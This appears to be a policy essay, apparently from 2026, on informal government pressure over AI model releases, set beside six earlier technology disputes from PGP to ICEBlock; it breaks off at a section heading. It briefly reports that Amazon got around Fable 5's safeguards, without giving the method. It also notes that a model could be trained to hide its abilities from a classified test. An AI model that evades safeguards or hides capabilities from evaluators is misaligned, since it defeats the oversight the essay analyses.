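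Officials who want to keep an open-weight model from the public have to ask the developer before release. Until then the developer usually holds the only copies, so a single phone call can stop anyone else from getting the model. After release, other people have copies that the developer can't take back.

A limited release gives officials more time only if the developer keeps the weights. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that in spring 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to offer its Claude Mythos Preview model to 70 organisations beyond the 50 that already had access. Anthropic ran the model itself, so it could add or remove organisations. Meta gave up that control over LLaMA in 2023 when it sent the weights to researchers.

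### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The best-documented private request of 2026 concerned closed models, and the developer refused it. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 for general use with safeguards meant to keep users from accessing Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

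On 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that it had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

Accounts of the request differ. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on 12 June, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and cited a "national security threat" without further details. Politico reported a 24-hour deadline, according to Digital Today. White House adviser David Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House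 to shut down* (2026)).

Anthropic could have complied within minutes, but it thought the danger was small. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Anthropic, 2026) described the technique as essentially asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, also thought the government had overreacted. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the government had never been known to use export controls against a particular frontier model, so Anthropic may also have doubted that the government would carry out its threat.

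Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then called Amodei, on President Trump's instructions, to say that a formal letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m. and required a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that Anthropic would have to take the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official cited in Axios's *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). By about 10 p.m. customers had lost access.

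### The authority behind the letter

Lutnick was using the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the act's regulations, Commerce can require a company to get a licence for a particular kind of transaction by sending it an "is informed" letter, without first publishing a rule. The head of its export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, later told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to (S&P Global (2026)).

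The letter cited 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which covers military-intelligence uses connected with a short list of countries, including China and Russia. But the letter restricted nationals of every foreign country and didn't explain what military-intelligence use the models served. It also cited 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis novel and uncertain, mainly because a person who sends a prompt to a hosted model never receives the model itself. The company Legion Legaltech made a similar argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for the lawsuit to block.

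Anthropic obeyed the letter and sent engineers to Washington to negotiate. It argued that it had already fixed the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) asked for more changes. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). Customers began to get Fable 5 back on 1 July, two to three weeks after losing it.

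The private request had failed, but the letter made later requests more credible. OpenAI held back its next model, GPT-5.6, while it discussed the release with officials every day, though it had received no known order. An administration official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration first. Another person described this as a "de-facto licensing regime".

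Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models under a statute with a transparent and fair process, but that the June order didn't meet that standard.

### The same demand with public weights

If Anthropic had published Fable 5's weights on 9 June, anyone could have downloaded them in the three days before Lutnick's letter arrived. Commerce's rules generally don't cover published software, and even if the letter had been valid, Anthropic could have met only part of the demand.

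| What officials obtained in June | What they could have obtained with public weights |
|---|---|
| Anthropic switched off both models for every customer | Anthropic closes its own service and asks hosts to remove the file, but downloaded copies keep working |
| Foreign nationals lost access | Foreign nationals keep any copies they already have |
| Anthropic strengthened the safeguards for all users | Anthropic publishes a safer version, which nobody has to install |
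| Trusted partners got Mythos 5 back before the public did | Partners get no head start, because everyone already has the weights |

Officials would also have had much less reason to worry about Amazon's jailbreak if Fable 5's weights had been available to download. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and much of Fable's protection depended on Anthropic monitoring how customers used it. Anthropic couldn't have monitored downloaded copies, and an attacker could have trained away the remaining refusals instead of searching for prompts that got around them.

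A demand after publication could still have limited access to the model. Few people own the computers needed to run a model of that size, so many users would have lost access if American hosts had stopped offering it. But a foreign government could have kept running its copy. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* suggests that foreign governments were among the users officials worried about most.

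### The voluntary review framework

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June 2026, Trump had signed an executive order on AI security. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework with developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had already signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department in May (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)).

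Under the order, a developer can ask whether its unfinished model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's cyber capabilities. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can use the model to improve their defences. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

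Section 3(c) of the order says that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for publishing or releasing a model. This limits only what officials can do under that section, so it doesn't protect developers from action under other laws. Commerce kept its powers under the export statute and used them against Anthropic ten days later.

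A developer that skips a voluntary review must therefore consider what else the government might do. Some industry representatives thought releasing a model without a review would be risky, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which draws on American news reports. Developers that sell to government agencies could also lose contracts.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. The next day it described the terms to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but it had no plans to publish them (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)). The public knows about the terms mainly from people who attended or heard about the meeting.

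By these accounts, the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers are supposed to submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review them. The government will keep the models in high-security environments with detailed access logs. The developer's own employees may also face limits on using the model during the review, which would be unusual.

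Test results have also become harder to see. In June the administration told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI published its assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 the following month, so either the pause was short or it didn't apply to them.

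### The exemption for open-weight models

American open-weight models were exempt from the framework in August (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The framework also didn't cover Chinese models, including the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot that worried officials most.

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials told companies on 4 August they were considering adding open-weight models to the framework. Xinhua reported that an exempt model might need a review later if its capabilities improved sharply.

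Being exempt spares open-weight developers a delay of up to 30 days, which helps those trying to catch up with closed competitors. But Nolan found that some in the industry feared customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could volunteer a model for review.

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds if an open-weight model is as capable as the closed models under review, because a fix after launch, like Anthropic's in June, would come too late. The framework's early access for trusted partners would also be especially useful for such a model. A power company could use the model to find and repair flaws in its own software before attackers received the weights.

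Officials could exempt weaker models without exempting every open-weight model by setting a capability threshold based on how dangerous a model is in tests. A small developer with a weak model would then never have to submit it. This would address the better argument for the open-weight exemption, which is that most American open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones, so reviewing them would have taken up small developers' time for little benefit.

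### Objections to unpublished rules

On 9 September more than 25 organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. They included Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right. In their letter, which ARI (2026) published, they accepted that the government may need to keep some parts secret but argued that it must disclose the framework's standards, structure and requirements. They said secrecy puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage and could entrench the largest companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its August discussions.

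Other critics disagree about what should replace it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, fears that private meetings are producing a licensing regime more arbitrary than anything the Biden administration proposed. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wants a civilian agency to take charge so that the public can question its decisions. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation has requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act.

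Officials' defenders justify the secrecy by citing national security and say the framework is still changing. The security argument is reasonable for the classified test, since a developer that knew the questions could train a model to hide its abilities. It's much weaker for withholding the definition of a covered model or the procedure for appealing a decision. A company can't prepare for rules it hasn't seen, and it can't easily tell whether officials are treating its competitors the same way.

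The White House had not published the framework as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This secrecy also makes the exemption for open-weight models hard to rely on, because officials could end the exemption without telling anyone outside the process.

### Threats against Chinese developers

Parts of the Trump administration had wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models since at least 2025. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four measures that officials considered that year:

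- Commerce could add several Chinese AI developers to the Entity List.
- The NSA and the Office of the National Cyber Director could publish an advisory about them, to discourage American companies from using their models.
- Trump could sign an executive order that let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach.
- Commerce could write rules against Chinese open-source models under its powers to protect domestic supply chains.

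The measures on hosting and supply chains would have affected published models the most, because American companies would have had to follow them whatever the Chinese developer did. They would also have been expensive for hosts. No company can honestly guarantee that a model has no hidden flaws, so many hosts would probably have dropped Chinese models rather than accept the liability.

Officials who didn't want regulation to slow innovation stopped all four. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser and one of the main opponents, later left. Axios found that support for restrictions grew again after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026.

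Treasury Secretary Bessent made the most explicit threat a few days before Moonshot was due to publish K3's weights. "Open source is not open season on American IP," he wrote on X, adding that companies that covertly distilled American models on a large scale could face sanctions and Entity List designations. TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta* (2026) notes that Moonshot denied the accusation.

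Moonshot could easily have delayed the upload, which is presumably what Bessent wanted. But Bessent had little power over the company. Moonshot had already finished training K3, and an Entity List designation would mainly restrict what American companies could sell to Moonshot in future. A delay would also have lost it much of the attention around the launch. Moonshot published the weights on schedule.

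Sanctions could have done more harm. The Treasury Department can use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to bar Americans from doing business with a foreign company. That could have stopped American hosts such as Fireworks AI from paying Moonshot for commercial rights to its models. Free downloads would have been harder to stop, because the act exempts "informational materials" and a court might decide that model weights qualify.

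Zhou's October survey of US policy found that the government had not listed any company over distillation. Of the measures the government dropped in 2025, the advisory came closest to being revived, when the NSA and two other agencies warned about distillation in September. The November limits on remote access to American chips may hurt Moonshot too, but they apply to Chinese companies generally, whether or not they distilled a model. The threat that officials did carry out in 2026 was against Anthropic, an American company that had not published its weights.

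### Who wants open models restricted

On 24 July, two days after the White House accused Moonshot, a group of technology companies published a letter defending open-weight models. Microsoft organised the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), and 235 companies had signed it by early August. DoorDash signed, although two House committees were then investigating its use of Chinese models.

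Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) accepts that a developer can't control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that banning open-weight models would still be a mistake, because defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. It also says outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models that they would miss in closed ones. The signatories want the government to give start-ups and researchers more computing power, and to deal with unlawful distillation through narrow rules that leave ordinary distillation alone.

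Many of the letter's signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run their own models, and cloud providers rent out computers for the same purpose. The letter is therefore weaker evidence of what would be best for the public, though its arguments could still be right.

Sacks makes the opposite accusation about OpenAI and Anthropic, writing in July that the leading closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". Economists call it regulatory capture when companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading labs or their allies had proposed ways to ban open-source models. Axios didn't name the source or the labs, so outsiders can't check the claim.

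OpenAI's public position doesn't fit the accusation well. It has published open-weight models and signed the July letter shortly after it was released. A spokesperson told Axios that progress by Chinese open-weight developers was "not an argument against openness" (*OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*). The company wants a national framework for evaluating new models but hasn't explained how that framework would treat open weights.

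Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In Anthropic's *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), Amodei argues that a ban on American businesses using Chinese models would protect companies like his from competition without stopping criminals, who would ignore it. He instead wants tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

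Amodei also disputes the signatories' claim that wide access helps defenders most. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute. This argument is persuasive for biology but less so for software, where defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws before an attacker does. Amodei thinks tests before release should settle how dangerous a particular model is.

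Anthropic's proposal could still restrict its strongest competitors. A test that measured what a model can do without its safeguards might stop a developer from publishing the weights, while a closed developer could pass with the same model by promising to filter and monitor its use. That difference would be justified if the model could help someone cause a catastrophe. If the threshold were too low, the rule would protect closed developers from competition with little gain in safety. Independent researchers would need to see the test and its results to tell which was the case, but the administration has classified the test it uses for its own reviews.

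## How informal pressure worked in earlier technology disputes

American officials pressured programmers and technology companies long before anyone published model weights. In six disputes between 1993 and 2025, they relied largely on investigations, letters, phone calls, purchases and public warnings. The disputes can be compared by what officials wanted, what leverage they had, what the company or author did, and whether the technology stopped spreading.

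### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991. The program encrypts email so that only the intended recipient can read it. Zimmermann distributed it free, according to *Zimmermann trying to retrieve rights to PGP from ViaCrypt* (Voorhees, 1996). That June someone posted it on Usenet, a network of discussion groups that people abroad could read. At the time, the State Department classed strong encryption software as a munition under the Arms Export Control Act. Anyone who knowingly exported it without a licence risked up to ten years in prison.

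Federal prosecutors in San Jose opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. They never explained what they hoped to achieve, but a conviction would presumably have discouraged other programmers from putting encryption online. Zimmermann was an easy target. He lived in the United States, needed lawyers, and spent nearly three years not knowing whether he would face trial. He maintained throughout that he had not put PGP on the internet (IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996). His lawyer said he had given it to friends as a political statement (The Irish Times' *Zimmermann case dropped*).

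Zimmermann kept promoting PGP, but the program no longer depended on him. In September 1992, before the investigation began, volunteers in the Netherlands and New Zealand helped release version 2.0 from outside the United States. Americans could legally import it but not send it back. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology began offering a later version to Americans and Canadians in 1994, and its press published the source code as a book the following year.

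On 11 January 1996 the prosecutors dropped the case without giving a reason. One of them, William Keane, told the Wall Street Journal that people shouldn't conclude that the internet was "now free for export", according to a mailing list post by McCullagh (1996). The writer Simson Garfinkel told the Associated Press (1996) that the government wanted to avoid the bad publicity of a trial while keeping everyone scared. Some programmers may well have been scared, but there is no way to know how many programs they decided not to publish.

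The same export rules did restrain companies that sold software. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, gave foreign customers a version with weak 40-bit keys, and in August 1995 a researcher in France broke one in eight days. Netscape couldn't ignore the rules, because it had a business to lose and its name was on every copy. The government relaxed most of the restrictions in 2000.

### Buying the Clipper chip

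In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls. The government would keep a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies, and police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves and listen. According to Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, the chip began each call by sending an encrypted copy of that call's temporary key, so that the government could recover it.

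Officials wanted the Clipper chip to become the normal way to encrypt phone calls. Congress had not required anyone to use it, so they tried to create a market for it. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 telephone devices containing the chip, and in February 1994 the government made its encryption system a federal standard. Officials also offered easier export licences for products that used the chip.

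Before the public announcement, officials persuaded AT&T to use Clipper in a telephone device it had intended to sell with DES, an established cipher that gave the government no special access. Other companies were much less willing. The New York Times (1994) reported that some executives feared a federal standard would be the first step towards making Clipper compulsory for private industry. In a statement that June, NIST (1994), the federal standards agency, insisted that private use was "strictly voluntary".

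By then Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, had found a way to use the encryption while keeping the government out. He had volunteered, unpaid, to test a prototype card from the same product family, according to an article in EFF's archive. *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) explains that the encrypted copy of the key travelled in a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The receiving chip checked this block before decrypting anything, but the check used a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values.

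A dishonest user could therefore generate random blocks until one passed. Each had a 1 in 65,536 chance, so the search would take 65,536 attempts on average. Blaze's card needed about 38 milliseconds per attempt:

*65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds, or about 42 minutes*

The receiving chip would then accept a block that contained no usable key, so a wiretapper would learn nothing from it. AT&T replied that Clipper worked in real time, whereas the card Blaze had tested was meant for email and stored files. This was a reasonable point about phone calls, since few callers would wait 42 minutes. But Blaze also described simpler methods for two people who had agreed to cheat.

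The flaw made the government's access less reliable, though it didn't expose anyone's calls to strangers. That access was the only thing Clipper offered officials that other encryption did not. Most private buyers already had little reason to choose the chip because its cipher was secret, foreign customers did not want a product the US government could unlock, and PGP was free. Of the 320 comments the government received on the proposed standard, only two supported it. Private companies bought very few of the devices, and by 1996 officials had turned to other proposals for access to keys.

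Government purchasing has changed private markets in other cases, such as through accessibility rules for federal technology. An accessible website is usually no worse for a private customer, so a vendor can sell one version to everyone. The Clipper encryption chip, however, made a product less attractive to everyone except the government. Officials who want companies to adopt an approved AI model would have the same difficulty if the model were worse or more expensive than a Chinese one that anyone can download.

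### WikiLeaks and its service providers

On 28 November 2010 WikiLeaks, an organisation that publishes leaked documents, began releasing some of the roughly 250,000 State Department cables it had obtained. The day before, the department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, had written to ask it to stop publishing, return the documents and delete its copies. WikiLeaks refused. Its founder, Julian Assange, was Australian and much of the organisation was outside the United States, so the letter had little force.

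WikiLeaks depended on American companies for several services. It had moved its website to servers rented from Amazon after an online attack. On 30 November, staff for Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, contacted Amazon to ask about the hosting. Amazon removed the site the next day, and Lieberman publicly called on every other company hosting WikiLeaks to do the same.

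Other companies soon followed. EveryDNS, which directed visitors from WikiLeaks' web address to the site's servers, ended its service on 2 December, saying that attacks on the site threatened its other customers. PayPal closed WikiLeaks' donation account within two days, and by 7 December MasterCard and Visa had also stopped processing payments to WikiLeaks.

Lieberman could not order any of this, and Amazon denied that a government inquiry had caused its decision. It said WikiLeaks had broken its terms by publishing material that it had no right to publish and that could endanger people. Amazon might have reached the same view without the call. But it was also seeking federal customers, whose business was worth far more than WikiLeaks' hosting fees, and it already hosted Recovery.gov, the government's website for tracking stimulus money. PayPal did not need a direct request. One of its executives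 said the company had acted after seeing Koh's letter to WikiLeaks.

The cables stayed online. WikiLeaks moved to European servers, and by mid-December supporters were running more than a thousand copies of the site. Several newspapers also had the cables. In September 2011 WikiLeaks published the whole collection without removing the names of people at risk, after a book revealed the password to an encrypted copy already in circulation.

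The loss of payment services did more lasting damage. WikiLeaks said in October 2011 that it had lost 95 percent of its revenue and would suspend publishing to raise money, though it had reason to emphasise the harm. It found other sources of money, including Bitcoin, and in 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court ordered a local payment company to resume its service. The Treasury Department had declined a congressman's request to add WikiLeaks to its sanctions list because it lacked the evidence. Private companies had therefore imposed much of the effect of sanctions without the government having to make a case for them.

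### The letter to Defense Distributed

Defense Distributed, a Texas group that publishes designs for homemade guns, uploaded the files for a plastic pistol called the Liberator on 5 May 2013. A 3D printer could make almost all of it, but the firing pin was an ordinary nail, according to Snopes (2018). Engadget reported that people downloaded the files more than 100,000 times within days.

On 8 May Glenn Smith, head of enforcement at the State Department's arms-export office, wrote to the group's founder, Cody Wilson. He warned that exporting technical data about weapons without approval was unlawful (Adelmann, 2013, *Feds Demand Wiki-Weapon Maker Pull 3D Gun Blueprints*). The department relied on the same statute that prosecutors had used to investigate Zimmermann, and argued that posting a file where foreigners could download it counted as an export.

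The letter covered the Liberator and nine other designs, as Reason's *Remove 3D Gun Plans, Demands State Department* notes. Wilson was to ask the State Department for a ruling on each and treat them all as controlled in the meantime, though Smith did not say that the department had already classified them. SiliconANGLE (2013) quotes the instruction that the data "should be removed from public access immediately". The Digital Media Law Project observed that Smith phrased this as a request, but that Wilson could expect sanctions if he ignored it.

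Wilson took the files down at once and put up a notice saying that the government claimed control of them. He submitted the ten designs for a ruling in June 2013, and the department took almost two years to answer. The temporary precaution therefore restricted what his group could publish for almost two years, and for most of that time there was no finding that the files were illegal.

The restriction did little to stop other people from getting the Liberator. File-sharing sites, including the Pirate Bay, had copies before Wilson received the letter. Officials had sent no letter to the other people who had copies, and would have needed to find them all, many outside the United States. In 2018 the department settled a lawsuit Wilson had brought and agreed to let him publish. A federal judge blocked this after several states objected, and Wilson began selling the files by mail to American customers.

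Silencing the Liberator's publisher also did not stop others from developing new designs, because someone with a cheap printer and enough skill could improve on his. In 2020 a designer in Germany released plans for the FGC-9, a much more capable gun that people could make without regulated parts, and fighters in Myanmar later used it against the country's military government. The letter kept one website from offering his files for several years, which may have prevented some casual visitors from downloading them.

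### From warnings about Huawei to a federal programme

American officials had worried for years that China's government could use Huawei's telephone network equipment for spying or sabotage. In 2010 Huawei tried to buy 3Leaf, an American technology firm, but withdrew, according to JD Supra. In February 2011 it published an open letter denying the allegations and inviting a full investigation, as the House Intelligence Committee's *Investigative Report on the U.S. National Security Issues* (2012) recounts.

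The committee accepted the invitation. Its investigators visited Huawei and a smaller Chinese competitor, ZTE, in China, and executives from both companies testified at a public hearing in September 2012 (House Intelligence Committee). In its report, published on 8 October, the committee argued that China had the means, opportunity and motive to misuse its telecommunications companies, and that Huawei had not given investigators enough evidence to ease their concerns. Much of the supporting material was in a classified annex. Huawei, ZTE and the Chinese government all rejected the findings (Burt, 2012, *Huawei, ZTE, China Strike Back at US Spying Claims*).

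The committee wanted American companies to choose suppliers other than Huawei and ZTE, federal agencies to keep the two companies' parts out of their systems, and regulators to block them from buying American firms (Pennington (2012), in *US panel*). Its report was not binding on any of them, but the biggest mobile networks had good reasons to listen because they needed government approval for mergers and wanted government contracts.

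In 2010 the Commerce Secretary telephoned the chief executive of Sprint, one of those networks, to express concern about Chinese equipment, and Sprint gave the contract to other suppliers. Three years later, when the Japanese company SoftBank needed a national security review to buy Sprint, the two companies promised to remove Huawei equipment from Clearwire, a network Sprint was taking over.

Small rural networks risked less by displeasing Washington than larger carriers did, and switching suppliers would have hurt them more. Huawei's equipment was cheap, and a network serving a few thousand people might struggle to afford a replacement. Many small networks kept buying it for years after the report. In 2018 the Rural Wireless Association estimated that at least a quarter of its members used equipment from Huawei or ZTE.

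Officials eventually turned to formal powers. Congress restricted federal purchases from the two companies in 2018, much as it had with Kaspersky, and Commerce put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019. In March 2020 Congress created a programme to pay smaller network operators to replace the companies' equipment, and that December it provided $1.9 billion. This covered only about 40 percent of the approved costs, so some operators delayed the work. In December 2024 Congress authorised another $3.08 billion, bringing the total to roughly $5 billion.

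Huawei lost nearly all of its prospects in the United States, but the government did not fund the removal of its equipment until eight years after the committee's warning. Its sales elsewhere grew fast, and its total revenue rose from about 220 billion yuan in 2012 to 859 billion in 2019. American warnings persuaded some allied governments to restrict it, but many countries continued to buy its equipment.

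### Apple's removal of ICEBlock

The iPhone app ICEBlock let users report where they had seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which carries out deportations, and alerted other users within five miles. Its developer, Joshua Aaron, says in a lawsuit that Apple's lawyers examined the app for five weeks before approving it in April 2025, according to Axios' *ICEBlock creator sues Trump officials over Apple ban* (2025).

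ICEBlock had about 20,000 users when CNN reported on it at the end of June. In response, officials accused CNN of endangering agents and suggested that the app's developer, Aaron, might face prosecution. The threats helped advertise the app. Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, later pointed out in a letter to Apple that downloads surged after the publicity (Raskin 2026). ICEBlock had more than 1.14 million users by the time Apple removed it, according to the think tank AEI.

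In September a gunman fired on an ICE office in Dallas and killed two detainees. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) says he used the ICEBlock app to track agents. The FBI's director had said, less specifically, that the gunman had searched for apps of this kind. The Justice Department contacted Apple on 2 October, and Apple removed ICEBlock within hours (Raskin 2026).

Officials needed much less from Apple than they had needed from Aaron. Apple controls which apps most American iPhone owners can install, so it alone could end nearly all new downloads of ICEBlock. The app was free, so Apple would lose almost no revenue by removing it. The Justice Department was also suing Apple, alleging that it maintained an illegal monopoly, and the Trump administration could decide what tariffs applied to iPhones made abroad. No public evidence shows that officials mentioned the lawsuit or tariffs,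 but Apple would have been aware of both anyway.

Accounts of why Apple removed the ICEBlock app conflict. Pam Bondi, then the attorney general, said she had contacted Apple "demanding they remove the ICEBlock app". Apple said at the time that it had acted on safety information from law enforcement. In a July 2026 letter to Raskin, the company cited concerns about agents' safety after the Dallas shooting, including some that the administration had raised (Sellers 2026, *Apple says it removed the ICEBlock app over fears of agents’ safety*). Raskin challenged this explanation in September (Mendes 2026, *Apple faces renewed scrutiny over removal of ICEBlock from the App Store*).

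Aaron sued Bondi and other officials in December 2025, and his lawyer regards Bondi's statement as an admission of coercion (Michigan Public, 2025). The Justice Department's lawyers reply that Aaron can't separate official criticism from Apple's own reasons for removing apps. Google's actions give that argument some support, since it removed a similar app at about the same time and said the department had not approached it (Immigration Policy Tracking Project). The case was still undecided in November 2026 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Aaron v. Bondi*).

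People who already had ICEBlock on their phones kept it after Apple's decision, but no one else could get it because it had no website or Android version. In *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, Tsai (2025) expected the service to die eventually, because existing users would receive no updates and couldn't move the app to a new phone. According to the court filings, Aaron also abandoned plans for an Android version after officials said he was under investigation.

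People could still share ICE sightings on websites and in group chats. In November 2026, the government agreed to a permanent court order barring it from further pressure over a Facebook group and Eyes Up, an app for videos of ICE operations (FIRE's *VICTORY*). The order does not cover ICEBlock.

### How far the comparison applies to open weights

Officials got the quickest results from large companies for which the disputed product was a tiny part of the business. Amazon acted against WikiLeaks, and Apple against ICEBlock, within about a day. Both companies had reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Zimmermann, by contrast, cared more about PGP than about any favour officials could do him.

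How easily people could copy the technology mattered at least as much. Wilson took down the Liberator files as soon as the State Department told him to, but they had already been downloaded 100,000 times, so removing them made little difference. ICEBlock had far more users than the Liberator had downloads, yet it was easier to suppress because users depended on Apple to update or reinstall it.

Six cases are too few to establish a rule, and famous disputes are not a representative sample. If a company quietly drops a product after a phone call, researchers may never hear of it, so informal pressure probably succeeds more often than the public record suggests. But Amazon and Apple also gave their own reasons for acting, so some of what looks like the effect of pressure might have happened anyway.

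Published weights resemble PGP and the gun files in that nobody can recall the copies. They differ in what a copy is worth to the person who has it. PGP fitted on a floppy disk and ran on an ordinary home computer. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a user would need at least ten of them to hold the model:

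*1,400 gigabytes ÷ 141 gigabytes ≈ 9.9 chips*

Most people who want to use such a model therefore rent access from a host. An American cloud company that offers Kimi K3 has other business to protect, as Amazon did in 2010, and might remove the model after a call from an official. Its customers would then have to buy hardware, find a foreign host or choose another model. Pressure on hosts would be much less effective against small models that run on a laptop, and developers keep making these more capable.

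Large models also become outdated and need to be replaced. Volunteers could write the next version of PGP, and a hobbyist could design a better gun, but training a leading model from scratch takes thousands of advanced chips and a skilled team. Volunteers can fine-tune an old model for particular tasks, but this rarely lets it catch up with the newest ones. If officials persuaded an American developer to stop publishing weights, its existing models would keep working but gradually fall behind, rather like an installed copy of ICEBlock.

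That would matter more to a company choosing a model for its customers than to a criminal, who may need only a model good enough to attack a poorly defended bank. It also assumes that officials can influence whoever trains the next version. Moonshot and Alibaba don't depend on Apple or Amazon to publish their weights, since Alibaba runs its own hosting site, ModelScope. Huawei is the closer precedent for them, because American pressure closed much of one market to the company, but it kept developing products and selling them elsewhere.

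| Case | What officials wanted | Their leverage | What the company or author did | Did the technology stop spreading? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGP, 1993–1996 | Apparently to punish the export of encryption and deter others | Threat of prosecution under arms-export law | Zimmermann denied posting PGP and kept supporting it | No; people abroad already had copies and released new versions |
| Clipper chip, 1993–1996 | Encryption that police could unlock | Federal purchases, a federal standard and easier export licences | AT&T adopted the chip; most companies did not | Clipper barely spread; encryption without government access continued to |
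| WikiLeaks, 2010 | An end to publication of the cables | Public and private appeals to companies with other business to protect | Amazon, PayPal, Visa and others withdrew their services | No; copies multiplied, but WikiLeaks lost much of its income |
| Defense Distributed, 2013 | Removal of ten gun designs | Implied penalties under arms-export law | Wilson took the files down within days of posting the Liberator | No; other sites had copies, and other people made new designs |
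| Huawei, from 2012 | Other suppliers for American networks | Warnings, merger reviews and federal contracts, then formal bans and funding | Large networks mostly avoided Huawei; many rural ones kept it until Congress offered to pay | Largely in the United States, after many years; not worldwide |
| ICEBlock, 2025 | Removal of the app | A Justice Department demand to Apple, which had much else at stake | Apple removed it within hours | New downloads stopped; installed copies remained, without updates |

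## What the Constitution and administrative law forbid

The First Amendment forbids officials from suppressing speech themselves or making a private company do it for them. Senator Lieberman's staff were free to ask Amazon why it hosted WikiLeaks, but they might have violated the First Amendment if they had threatened the company. The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA) adds rules for how federal agencies make binding decisions. Neither law is certain to protect open-weight developers, because courts haven't settled whether model weights are speech and many of the developers are abroad.

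### When a request becomes a threat

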